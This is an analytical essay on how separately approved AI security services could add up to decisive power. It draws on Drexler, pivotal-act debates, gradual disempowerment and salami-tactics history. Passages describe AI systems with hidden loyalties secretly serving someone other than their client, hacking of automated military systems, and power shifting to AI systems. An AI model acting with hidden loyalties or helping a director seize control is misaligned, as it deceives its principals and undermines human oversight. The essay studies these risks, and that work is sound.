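# How separately approved AI deployments could add up to decisive power

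## What is the worry about power built from approved AI deployments?

Some researchers who expect dangerous AI systems hope to protect the world with other AI systems that would watch for attacks, defend networks and enforce limits on what anyone may build. In most versions of this plan, the systems arrive one at a time, and a legislature, agency or board approves each one for a specific job. The worry is that the approved systems together could give whoever commands them more power than everyone else combined, even though nobody ever considered granting that much.

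Suppose that in 2028 a parliament authorizes an AI service that finds and blocks intrusions into power grids, banks and hospitals. In 2030 the trade ministry authorizes a second service, which tracks where advanced AI chips are and roughly what they are computing. In 2032, after a frightening accident, a group of allied governments authorizes a third, which can switch off any data centre that seems to be running an AI system out of human control. Each body has good reasons to approve the application in front of it. Then the government reshuffles its departments and puts all three services under one security agency without asking the allies. The agency can now see into the networks, find the computing power and turn it off.

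The three systems are *AI services*. Each does a bounded task for a client, unlike the AI agents that people fear, which pursue open-ended goals. Each authorization is a *step*, and so is each separately authorized extension, such as a longer list of chips to track. The parliament, the ministry and the allied governments are *reviewers*, the people or bodies whose approval a step needs. The security agency is the *director*, whoever can command the deployed services. A company or a small group could also fill this role. The *combined system* consists of all the approved services and the powers they give their director. Its official purpose is *stabilization*, the use of AI to prevent any actor, human or AI, from seizing control or causing a global catastrophe.

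An actor has *decisive power* when its capabilities are great enough, relative to everyone else's, that the rest of the world together could not stop or remove it. The agency in the example may fall well short of that, since other countries may have chips it doesn't know about. The reshuffle looks something like a *fait accompli*, a change someone makes without asking, which others must then accept or go to the trouble of reversing. None of the reviewers carried out a *cumulative review*, which would have meant judging each step together with the steps before it and those likely to follow.

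### Drexler's world of services

The idea of AI as a collection of services owes most to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler looked at how people make AI and what they use it for. Developers build systems that perform tasks, such as translation. As they automate more tasks, including those of AI research, the range of services widens until it covers nearly everything, including the development of new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. In such a world, agents are one kind of product among many. He was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, in which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a single mind-like agent that improves itself and pursues a goal.

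A system of services, Drexler argues, need not behave like one agent with one goal. That goes some way to answer the fear that the combined system will develop purposes of its own. It does nothing about a human director who supplies the purposes. He lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his model, and he expects that rapid progress with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competing groups, which would in effect concentrate strong capabilities in a leader. He thinks the opposite arrangement is possible too, with complementary capabilities divided among institutions that depend on one another and can see what the others do. The services model is compatible with both. (Since 2019 general-purpose language models have taken on many jobs that one might have expected separate specialized systems to do, so a single developer can stand behind services that look unrelated.)

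Section 32 of Drexler's report applies the model to security. Security already comes from services such as police and local surveillance, military intelligence, arms control, and defensive weapons. Drexler suggests that superintelligent-level services could provide security so well that people could live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share their values. He calls this an "AI-stable world" and gives it four elements.

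1. Before deployment, AI "red teams" design attacks while "blue teams" design defences. The simulations can tilt the physics in favour of the attackers and still give the defenders arbitrarily large advantages in quantity.
2. Defenders deploy the resulting security services ahead of any threat, with more than adequate physical and computing resources.
3. Surveillance of physical activity continues indefinitely. It must yield enough information to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could do.
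4. Physical security measures also continue, with ample resources to forestall threats. Crude ones might require strong interventions or tight limits on what resources people may hold; he presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

This requires a head start, but not a solution to the problem of giving an AI agent good values. Drexler argues that high-level services can come before dangerous agents, and that "unopposed preparation" in the meantime makes a strong defence possible. He assumes that civilizations with such services could mobilize "literally astronomical" resources for a goal this important.

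Drexler acknowledges that his sketch leaves a lot out. At the start he sets aside what he calls thorny questions of human perceptions, preferences and objectives. Near the end he grants that impartial AI security raises further questions about policy, physical enforcement and "the entrenchment of constitutional orders", and that the transition raises more, including how the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to lead to outcomes that most people approve. He doesn't try to answer these questions, though they are most of the problem when the worry is about approved deployments.

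### Large by present standards, or larger than everyone else

Drexler distinguishes supercapabilities, which are enormous by present standards, from superpowers, which are enormous compared with what everyone else can do at the time. He takes the second term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an agent has a superpower in some field, such as hacking or strategic planning, only if its capabilities "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at any time, and a world full of brilliant AI hackers has many supercapabilities but no hacking superpower. Whether anyone gets a superpower depends on the situation as well as the technology, and Drexler stresses that people may be able to choose the situation.

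This is reassuring only up to a point, because a superpower depends on capability relative to everyone else's, and the director can raise that ratio either by building more capability or by reducing what others have. Let *D* be the director's capability in some strategically important field and *R* be everyone else's combined, and suppose *D* starts at 1 and *R* at 5. To overtake the rest of the world by building, the director would have to grow more than fivefold while the others stood still. Now suppose capability in the field depends on computing power, and the director can switch off nine tenths of what the others have. *R* falls to 0.5 while *D* stays at 1, leaving the director with twice the capability of everyone else combined.

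Surveillance that establishes a ceiling on other people's capabilities and enforcement that keeps them under it act on *R*, so the security measures in section 32 bear directly on the distinction in section 31. Drexler wants services that ensure physical security "regardless of the preferences of unaligned or hostile actors", including superintelligent ones. Perhaps nobody has a superpower if many parties share command of these services, but a single party that commands them all seems to have something very close to decisive power, and that power comes from the services working as intended.

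### Would anyone oppose the preparations?

Drexler ends section 32 with objections to a rival plan, in which one AI agent with good values takes control of the world and runs it for everybody's benefit. He thinks nobody could define human values in a way everyone accepts, or build a system that people would trust with the job. He adds that it would be difficult to take control, "whether openly or by attempted stealth", without provoking effective pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors.

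That last point seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with "unopposed preparation". The preparations end in very well-resourced systems of surveillance and enforcement. If powerful actors would pre-empt a bid for control, why would they let somebody assemble these systems? One answer is that they never examine the systems together. A committee on infrastructure sees the grid defence, a committee on trade sees the chip register, and neither sees anything alarming. In that case, we can infer very little from the lack of opposition about whether people would accept the combined system.

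The word "unopposed" causes some of the awkwardness. Drexler may mostly mean unopposed by hostile superintelligent agents, which on his account need not exist yet during the preparation. But rival governments will exist, with their own armies and AI programmes. In his passage on preparation, Drexler argues that the resources would be available, but he doesn't argue that the parties supplying them would agree on who commands the result.

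Judging by his wording, Drexler might reply that the services he imagines are "impartial, genuinely defensive" ones. He blames today's arms races partly on the offensive potential of weapons that their owners call defensive, which gives neighbours a reason to arm in turn (political scientists call this the security dilemma). If the services had no offensive potential, neighbours would not have that reason, and powerful actors could watch the services being deployed openly and still have no motive to stop them.

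For some services this is a good reply. Drexler points out that practical operating systems already exist with mathematically provable security guarantees. Such an operating system makes a computer harder to break into, and it need not give anyone power over the computer's owner. The reply is much weaker for the shutdown service in the example above. Turning off a rogue data centre is the same operation as turning off a competitor's, and only the director's order differs. Whether such a service is impartial depends on how somebody uses it, but reviewers have to approve it beforehand, possibly before they know who will be in charge in ten years. The reply could still succeed if someone built the command structure to stay impartial, say by dividing control among parties that distrust each other. But the reassurance would then come from the command structure, which is left open.

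### One drastic act or many smaller ones

People in AI safety who favour many smaller measures usually want to avoid a *pivotal act*, a single large action that one actor takes to end the danger from uncontrolled AI. The original definition is broader and covers actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It appears in the online post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, whose author thinks most people picked up the term from context and never read the article that defined it.

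The best-known case for needing such an act comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*. He expects that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at all kinds of tasks, five others will be able to as well. A cautious group that builds only a weak, harmless system doesn't help, because that system doesn't stop the others. He therefore argues that somebody has to use a powerful system to prevent everyone else from building a deadly one. His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says that he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power is needed. He also writes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", so he doesn't think anything gentle would be enough.

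Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, argued that plans of this kind do harm long before anyone carries them out. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who are willing to accept that. Other institutions stop trusting it. Rivals who hear of the intention fear for their property and physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

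Two months later, Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, described how the world might get the result of a pivotal act without any single actor carrying one out. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters is in place to shut down any infrastructure that appears to be running rogue AI agents. One institution imposing this on the world would be a pivotal act. Critch calls it a *pivotal process* when several states and companies each do part of the work, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in various jurisdictions.

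Critch thinks the process is safer because it can change the world piecemeal rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier, because its organizers won't keep "setting off alarm bells" by planning to change the world unilaterally, and won't have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He grants that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

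Another advantage of the process over the act is that it gives people chances to refuse. Any government along the way can turn down its emitters, or demand a say in when they fire. This helps a lot if the government understands what it would be joining, but much less if it sees only a request to install some equipment. The lack of alarm that Critch counts in favour of the process is ambiguous in the same way. People may raise no alarm because no participant is trying to remake the world, or because no participant can tell that the parts together will remake it. He clearly means the first. His definition also covers who carries out the parts but not who commands the finished network, so even if twenty governments installed the emitters, one control room could fire them all.

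Yudkowsky raised this gap in the first comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked Critch to define "way more secure" and to describe the world dictatorship that would be running the emitters. He wanted to know how it would monitor every computer, what violence it would use on countries that refused, who would control any drones it had, and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary these things are. He argued that proposals sound less scary when their steps are left vague, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

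The tone is sarcastic, but the point supports a serious argument about the total power required. If preventing every dangerous AGI takes as much power as Yudkowsky believes, dividing the work among forty institutions doesn't reduce that total. Together, they must still be able to find and stop any project anywhere, over its owner's objections. Someone who thinks he overestimates the requirement, and that better computer security plus a few agreements would be enough, can support a pivotal process that never comes near decisive power. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous the combined system would be is therefore a disagreement about how strong stabilization has to be.

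Later commenters under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* supplied some of the missing detail. One, who described a career in hardware and software systems, asked what would count as evidence of a rogue AI and who would run the detector. This commenter believed that non-nuclear pulse devices still rely on chemical warheads, which would make an "emitter" not very different from a missile. If so, a false alarm about a computer in China could lead a system in the United States to fire something like a missile at China. The commenter was unsure of the engineering, and other shutdown methods might be gentler, but a board could easily approve an emitter without discussing any of this.

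Another participant in the same discussion worried that adding steps, layers and actors to a process would obscure its central action and make flaws harder to spot. This person wanted pivotal acts to stay open for debate, and distinguished two meanings of "safer": less likely to cause a bad outcome, and less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but much more harm followed from the lack of testing. The commenter used this example to argue against excessive caution, but it applies equally to approvals. A reviewer can establish that a chip register will cause no harm without knowing what will follow once somebody connects it to a shutdown service.

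### Three questions that can come apart

A large set of bounded AI services might give one director decisive power, or it might remain a set of useful tools that the rest of the world could resist or replace. Which outcome is more likely depends on technology and strategy. If the services can't add up to decisive power, there is little left to worry about.

Reviewers might not notice the combined power of the services they approve. Rivals sometimes let through a series of gains because each is too small to be worth a fight, a pattern strategists call salami tactics. Similarly, a regulator deciding whether one service is safe may have no reason to consider how much power all the services add up to. Even so, a set of services that could dominate the world might be so conspicuous that somebody would object in time.

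Even if every reviewer were perfectly informed, there would still be a question of whether approving each step counts as valid consent to the whole. The trade ministry in the example might have foreseen both the shutdown service and the reshuffle, and approved its chip register anyway because the register was worth having. People could still dispute whether, by approving the register, the ministry had also agreed to what the agency could do with all three services.

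## How could separate AI services add up to decisive power?

Approving four AI services might give a director four useful tools or the means to overpower anyone, depending mostly on how the services interact. They can multiply each other's effects, share a supplier who can command them all, become too hard to drop, or lead rivals to let their own defences lapse.

### Services that multiply each other

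Here is an example with made-up numbers. A director wants to be able to stop a rival's AI project against the rival's will. To do this, the director has to detect the project, locate its data centres, decide what to do in time, and act. All four steps have to succeed, and we assume that they succeed independently. At the start, the director succeeds at each step half the time, so the chance of stopping the rival is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Reviewers then approve four services, one after another, and each service raises the chance of success at one step from 0.5 to 0.9.

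| Service approved | Ability it raises | Chance of stopping the rival | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.06 | – |
| Network monitoring | Detect | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Chip register | Locate | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Crisis planning | Decide | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Remote shutdown | Act | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Each step multiplies the director's chance by 1.8, but the early steps add little because the chance is still small. The last step adds almost six times as much as the first, and it is the only one that raises the chance above one half.

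The reviewer of the chip register learns that the service raises the chance of finding a hidden data centre from 50% to 90%. The reviewer of the shutdown service learns that it does the same for the chance of switching one off. If the first of the four reviewers asked about the chance that all four tasks succeed, they would learn that it rises from 6% to 11%, which hardly seems a reason to refuse. The last reviewer would see a rise from 36% to 66%, but this rise is larger because remote shutdown is reviewed last, not because it is more dangerous. Any of the four services would add five points if it came first and 29 if it came last. Averaged over all possible orders, each adds about 15 points.

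The chance rises most steeply at the end because all four abilities are needed. If any one of the four services were enough to stop the rival, the chance would start at 94% and the steps would add 5 points, then 1, then 0.2, then 0.04. Economists call goods that can replace one another substitutes, and goods that are worth more together complements. Each new service matters less than the one before when the services are substitutes, but more when they are complements. A reviewer of complementary services who relaxes after several harmless approvals is therefore becoming less careful as each approval matters more.

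A 66% chance of stopping one rival is far from decisive power. If the director faced five such rivals and each attempt were independent, the chance of stopping all five would be only 12%. If engineers then improved each service so that it worked 99% of the time instead of 90%, that chance would rise to 82%. Each upgrade adds nine percentage points to an ability that the original deployment raised by forty, and an agency could easily classify the upgrades as maintenance.

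### One supplier behind several services

The example assumes that all four services answer to the same director. A government can arrange this by reorganizing its departments, but it can also happen without any formal change. Suppose four ministries each command one service, and all four bought theirs from the same company, which regularly updates the underlying model. Although the services officially have four different directors, whoever can alter the model may be able to alter what all four services do.

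*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considers how somebody with primary control over a very advanced AI system might use it against a state. They could use systems with hidden loyalties, which secretly serve someone other than their official client, or hack into automated military systems and take them over. In either case, the official chain of command would not reliably show who controls the systems.

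Services that share a model also may not succeed or fail independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. People usually see this as a weakness, because one flaw can bring everything down at once, but it can also help a director who needs every ability to work. If the four services always succeed or fail together, the chance of stopping the rival is 0.9 rather than 0.66. The other tenth of the time, everything fails, including the defences the public was relying on.

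Still, a company that supplies several services doesn't automatically control what they do. A ministry can run the model on its own machines, test new versions before installing them, and keep a second supplier. The company's control also depends on what the services share. If it hosts all four in its data centres, it can probably turn them off, but it can't necessarily make them do what it wants.

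### Services that are hard to switch off

A reviewer who is reassured by being able to withdraw approval later might well keep the legal power to do so but lose the practical option. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in the human ability to do a task once they expect AI to take it over, even before it does. For example, a power company that uses an AI service to block intrusions could switch it off in the first year and put its own security staff back on nights. Six years later, the staff have left, nobody has trained replacements, and switching off the service would leave the grid open to attack.

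The supplier or director gains leverage from this without planning to. Stix and colleagues describe an unintentional seizure of power in which governments come to rely on a company's AI for critical strategic operations, giving the company control of a chokepoint. They suggest that such a company might start by advising governments and gradually replace democratic institutions as the place where society makes its decisions.

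AI can also make states depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They compare states that lose this need to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less reason to listen to the public. Security forces matter most, because soldiers and police can refuse an order or let a government fall. A ministry that applies for an automated border patrol will list the salaries it would save, but it probably won't mention the loss of guards who might have refused an unlawful order.

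### Rivals who stop defending themselves

The director's relative position can also improve when the director takes no new action. Suppose the director offers its network defence free to friendly countries, and one of them closes its own cyber-defence unit to save money because the unit now looks like a duplicate. If the director ever wanted to disable that country's data centres, the director's chance of success at the "act" stage might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the same improvement that the shutdown service brought in the example. No reviewer would have considered this change, because there was no new deployment.

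This probably applies much more to allies and customers than to enemies. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push states to adopt AI to avoid losing relative power, but a hostile government is unlikely to hand its defence to the country it fears. Allies, however, are often best placed to restrain a director, and if they have given up the means to do so, fewer actors can.

Countries may also have little choice about which AI services they accept. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical 2040 in which the world has split into American-led and Chinese-centred technological blocs, and smaller nations must join one or risk economic isolation. Such a country might accept its bloc's security services along with everything else, even if it had doubts about them.

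### Four accounts of AI and power

Researchers have described several ways AI could leave most people without power. These are easy to confuse, but they differ in whether anyone has to intend the outcome, whether someone ends up in charge, and whether anyone has to approve anything.

In *Gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for people. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to companies that don't. Workers no longer receive most of the income, and their influence over markets, culture and government shrinks. There may be no human winner, because much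 of the power could pass to AI systems. The process involves many decisions to buy and use AI, but no official has to approve the process itself.

Kasirzadeh's *accumulative risk* is the risk that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her 2040 scenario, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already worn down trust and institutions when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Some of the people involved have bad intentions, but nobody intends the collapse or gains control through it. The part of her account that applies to approved services is the "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks deal with separate kinds of risk and dangers can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them.

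In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the concentration of power as an accumulative risk, alongside mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge. They describe such systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended and that can arise without any AI system behaving badly. This description fits a director who ends up with too much power by accident, but not one who was aiming for it.

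*AI-enabled coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar studied in 2025, do require intent. Stix and colleagues, who draw on that work, note that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, whereas a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. The group could use hidden loyalties and hacking, develop weapons in secret, or paralyse the defenders before they could organize. A coup becomes much easier if the armed forces and security agencies have already adopted the group's AI, which they may have done through a proper process.

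*Undetected accumulation* happens inside an AI company. Stix and colleagues focus on internal deployment, where a company uses its most advanced systems itself before, or instead of, releasing them. The company could use these systems for AI research, then use the resulting systems for more of it. In one illustration, AI help raises the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold, so that what used to be a year's progress takes six months. Because the gains come from software, outsiders wouldn't see a sudden purchase of chips or electricity. An executive with a few trusted researchers might then misuse the systems deliberately, or drift into misuse through what Stix and colleagues call "benign mission creep". This scenario has a clear beneficiary and depends on the absence of outside approval.

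| Account | Does someone have to intend it? | Does someone end up in charge? | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Not necessarily | No, ordinary adoption is enough |
| Accumulative risk | No, though single disruptions may be deliberate | No | No |
| AI-enabled coups | Yes | Yes, a person or small group | Not for the coup, though earlier approvals can help |
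| Internal deployment | No, but it can be deliberate | Yes, a company or people within it | No, the lack of outside review is the problem |
| Separately approved services | No | Yes, the director | Yes, for each step |

Separately approved services are an unusual route to decisive power because someone approves each one. They can also provide the means for other routes. People might automate an army for good reasons, one approval at a time, and years later someone might use that army in a coup. A company could also sell modest, carefully reviewed services to a government while keeping a far more capable model to itself, then use that model to find weaknesses in the services it had sold.

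These accounts are better evidence that the outcomes they describe are possible than that they are likely, and none includes a measured probability. Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment, and the scenarios from Stix and colleagues are hypothetical. The history of rentier states gives some support to the account from Kulveit and colleagues, but no state has yet replaced most of its taxpayers and soldiers with machines.

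### Would competing directors check each other?

Suppose five governments and companies each direct their own AI services and distrust one another. Each one's capabilities could then help stop any of the others. If the five are equally capable, each faces opponents with four times its own capability, and doubling everyone's services doesn't change that ratio. AI services could therefore become enormously powerful without anyone coming close to decisive power.

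This objection defeats any argument that goes straight from "AI services are becoming very powerful" to "somebody will be able to control everyone else". Kulveit and colleagues answer a related objection, that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check. They reply that the connections between these systems can also work against people, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Using one system to correct another can also just move the problem. If AI takes over most jobs and the state supports everyone from the profits, people depend on the state just when it no longer depends on their taxes. Similar incentives also push firms, governments and individuals towards relying on AI.

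Those replies show how ordinary people could lose influence while the big players keep balancing each other, but not that one of the big players wins. Five directors could limit each other's power for decades without any of them needing to listen to the public.

 So the objection holds against decisive power in particular, but it offers the public much less comfort than it first appears to.

How the directors divide the services also matters. Suppose two directors each hold all four services from the invented example and can use them on each other. When the chance of success was 6%, striking first would have been foolish. At 66%, a director who expects an attack has a reason to attack first, so the balance becomes less stable as the services improve. Now suppose each director holds two of the four. If one refuses to cooperate, the other has two abilities at 0.9 and two at 0.5. Because these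 multiply, its chance of stopping a rival falls from 66% to 20%, so a single refusal has a large effect, just as the last approval did.

For the services to add up to decisive power despite competition, several safeguards would have to fail:

1. Separate command would have to give way, through a merger, a shared supplier, a successful hack or a pact between directors.
2. Anyone holding a necessary service would have to lose the ability to refuse, because the leading director could replace or coerce them.
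3. The people who operate the services would have to obey, or be too few to matter.
4. Other directors would have to respond too late.

Fast progress makes a late response more likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. A rival one year behind would then be missing more than ten years of progress at today's pace. They want governments to spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the most advanced AI available to many parties. They also think people need to arrange some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, before progress speeds up.

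However, stabilization may keep most actors from having the same dangerous capabilities that could check a director. How much access to allow depends on whether one is more afraid of a reckless newcomer or an unchecked director.

### Why a lead need not last

Even a director that overcame all its competitors might not keep its power. Sienicki and Sienicki divide permanent disempowerment into four steps: people hand over authority to AI, they lose meaningful influence, they lose any realistic way of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, and evidence of delegation establishes only the first. People who have delegated authority may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

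Measures of concentration are weak evidence about the later links. A company could earn 90% of the world's AI revenue, and a government with courts and police could still tax it or break it up. A service that can shut down other people's data centres might be a tiny part of the AI market. A director's advantage can also fade as staff leave or rivals adapt. If rivals learned to hide their data centres, and the director's chance of locating them fell from 90% to 30%, its chance of stopping one of those rivals would fall from 66% to 22%.

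A company with a large lead usually can't stop others from trying to catch up, but a director of stabilization services could class every serious competitor as dangerous and have the services stop it.

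## Why do opponents let small steps pass?

A competitor that expects a director to shut it down one day would do best to object early, while the director's services are still weak. Yet rivals often let an opponent make small gains until they can no longer stop it. Most research on why they do this is about political parties and territory, and most of it covers gains that someone took without asking permission.

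### Hungary, 1945 to 1949

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from the Communist takeover of Hungary. In the free election of 1945, the Communists won 17% of the vote and the Smallholders, a broad centre-right party, won 56.5%, according to Time's *HUNGARY*. But Soviet troops occupied the country, and the Soviet authorities insisted on a coalition in which the Communists held the Interior Ministry. Over the next three and a half years, the Communists' opponents lost their places one group at a time.

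| When | Who lost their place | Who formally decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | About 20 Smallholder members of parliament whom the left called reactionaries | The Smallholders' own leaders expelled them, after an alliance of left-wing parties and trade unions demanded it |
| Early 1947 | Smallholders whom the police accused of conspiracy | Parliament lifted the immunity of several members, but refused to do so for Béla Kovács, the party's general secretary; Soviet troops arrested him anyway |
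| May 1947 | Ferenc Nagy, the Smallholder prime minister | He resigned under threat while he was in Switzerland, and a more pliable Smallholder replaced him |
| November 1947 | The Independence Party, which had just won 49 seats | An electoral court cancelled the seats |
| June 1948 | The Social Democrats | The party merged with the Communists, after expelling members who opposed the merger |
| 1949 | The remaining parties | They dissolved or joined a single list, the only one voters could choose in May |

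At nearly every stage, someone other than the Communists made a formal decision. But the arrest of Kovács suggests that these decisions had little effect, since it went ahead even though parliament had refused to approve it.

Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader, later explained the method in a party journal. Time quotes him as comparing it to "cutting up a salami, thin slice after thin slice". For example, the party first asked only for state control of the banks, then for the nationalization of three big ones. Rákosi wrote that the leadership discussed its goal, a dictatorship of the proletariat, only in small circles because any open talk of it would have alarmed the party's coalition partners.

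Rákosi certainly used the phrase and made it famous, but he may not have coined it. Popik's *Salami Tactics* cites a dictionary by Alan Bullock and Oliver Stallybrass that credits him with coining it in the late 1940s. But the account that made it famous was a lecture he gave at the party's college in February 1952, after the takeover. It was published in Hungarian as *Népi demokráciánk útja* and in English as *How we took over Hungary*.

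The late date also matters for the history. Mazower (1998) argues in *Dark Continent* that salami tactics were a tidy pattern that commentators later imposed on muddled, opportunistic events. Rákosi had an obvious reason to present himself as a man with a plan. If Mazower is right, a series of small gains can end in total control even when nobody planned them as a series.

Hungary is also weaker evidence for the power of small steps than its fame suggests. Rákosi admitted that the party made an exception to its method when it demanded full control of the secret police, which it held "from the first day". He also said that no armed revolt was possible with Soviet troops in the country. The Smallholders may have yielded because each demand was small, or because they couldn't have won a fight over a large one.

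### Gains too small to fight over

The economist Thomas Schelling brought the idea into Cold War strategy. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he describes a child told by his parents not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, which doesn't quite count as going in. When nobody objects, he stands up, and he is no wetter than before. Then he wades around, and soon his parents are asking him not to swim too far out.

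When a rule has a fuzzy edge, a threat to punish clear violations does little against someone who never commits one. Schelling wrote that an intruder can begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then expand gradually. If the intruder meets resistance, it can claim that the trespass was a mistake and withdraw without embarrassment, having learned how serious the defender is.

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation. This excludes concessions the rival agreed to beforehand. It also excludes one-off faits accomplis. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956.

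Maass uses a simple game to work out when the tactic should appeal. One state decides whether to grab something, and its rival decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. Suppose retaliating costs the rival *r* and undoes the grab with probability *v*. The grab itself costs the rival *i* in lost influence, and the rival expects it to lead to further losses of *x*. Retaliating then saves *v*(*i* + *x*) on average, so the rival should accept whenever *r* is larger than that. Maass derives five conditions that favour salami tactics:

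1. Retaliation would be expensive for the rival.
2. The rival would probably fail to reverse the grab.
3. The grab is cheap to carry out.
4. The rival has little fear of further grabs.
5. The state making the grab expects it to open up more gains.

This list ends with a tension, because the state has to expect more gains while its rival expects few. According to Maass, states try to maintain this difference by giving respectable reasons, claiming limited aims, or blaming private citizens. This gets harder with every slice, since frequent and brazen grabs make the larger ambition obvious.

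His main case is the American annexation of Florida. Spain held Florida with a handful of badly defended forts while rebellions broke up its empire elsewhere. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. The Americans took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, ordered to deal with the Seminole, captured every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St Augustine. President Monroe told Spain that Jackson had acted on his own, while Secretary of State Adams used the captured forts to press for a deal.

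Spain gave up Florida in the treaty of 1819, in return for a firm boundary in the west and an American promise to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain. Spanish leaders understood what the Americans were doing, and some called it Machiavellian, but a war over Florida would have endangered what was left of their empire. Six years after accepting the boundary, John Quincy Adams told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving it.

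Maass finds similar behaviour in 2008, when Russia separated Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia, and in 2014, when it annexed Crimea. Russian soldiers without insignia set up checkpoints in Crimea while Vladimir Putin called them local self-defence groups. Ukraine's interim government told its forces not to resist. An interview from the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

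Putin probably expected sanctions over Crimea, and by the end of 2015 his prime minister estimated that they had cost Russia more than $100 billion. Maass explains Putin's decision with another result from his game, that a state may go ahead despite expecting punishment if it values the gain enough and the other side probably can't reverse it.

Maass chose both cases because they fit his model closely, so we can't infer from them how often the tactic works. For his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman collected data on all land grabs by fait accompli since 1918. Two thirds targeted a grey area, such as an unclear border or an island between two countries, and he found that these grabs more often gained land without provoking a war. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports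 that a later version of the data includes 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. Maass cites Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by threatening another state into giving it up.

Altman finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). His book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 conquest attempts from 1918 to 2024, including failed ones, according to the description at the bookseller Sanctum Books.

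These figures are good evidence that taking a little without asking is a common way to gain territory. They are much weaker evidence on whether small gains add up, because they count each seizure separately. The only island one country ever takes is counted the same way as the first of ten taken by another.

### When is a small loss worth resisting?

Suppose a defender would lose 10 by resisting, and an opponent plans to take five slices, each worth 4 to the defender. A defender who considers each slice separately never resists, because 4 is less than 10, and eventually loses 20. If resisting the first slice would end the series, a defender who looks ahead resists then, losing 10 instead of 20. An opponent who knows this probably won't start.

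An opponent can get a slice past a defender who looks ahead only if the defender doubts that more slices are coming. Suppose the defender thinks the opponent will take all the rest with probability *q*. Resisting the first slice loses the defender 10, but saves 4 for certain and the other 16 with probability *q*, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 37.5%. A defender who puts the chance at 30% can sensibly let the slice go, given what it knows.

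Each further slice makes the defender more suspicious but leaves less to protect. Resisting is worthwhile at the second slice only if *q* is above 50%, and at the third only if it is above 75%. At the fourth, only 8 is left to save, so even a defender who is certain about the plan should give up. If suspicion grows too slowly, resisting may never look worthwhile.

The tactic can also work without any uncertainty if resisting doesn't stop the opponent from trying again. If the defender loses 10 by blocking a slice worth 4, and the opponent tries again the next year, blocking all five slices would mean losing 50 to protect something worth 20. Resisting can also be a net loss if it only sometimes ends the series. With a 40% chance of ending it, resisting at the start saves 8 on average, which is still less than the 10 lost by resisting.

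### When each gain makes the next one easier

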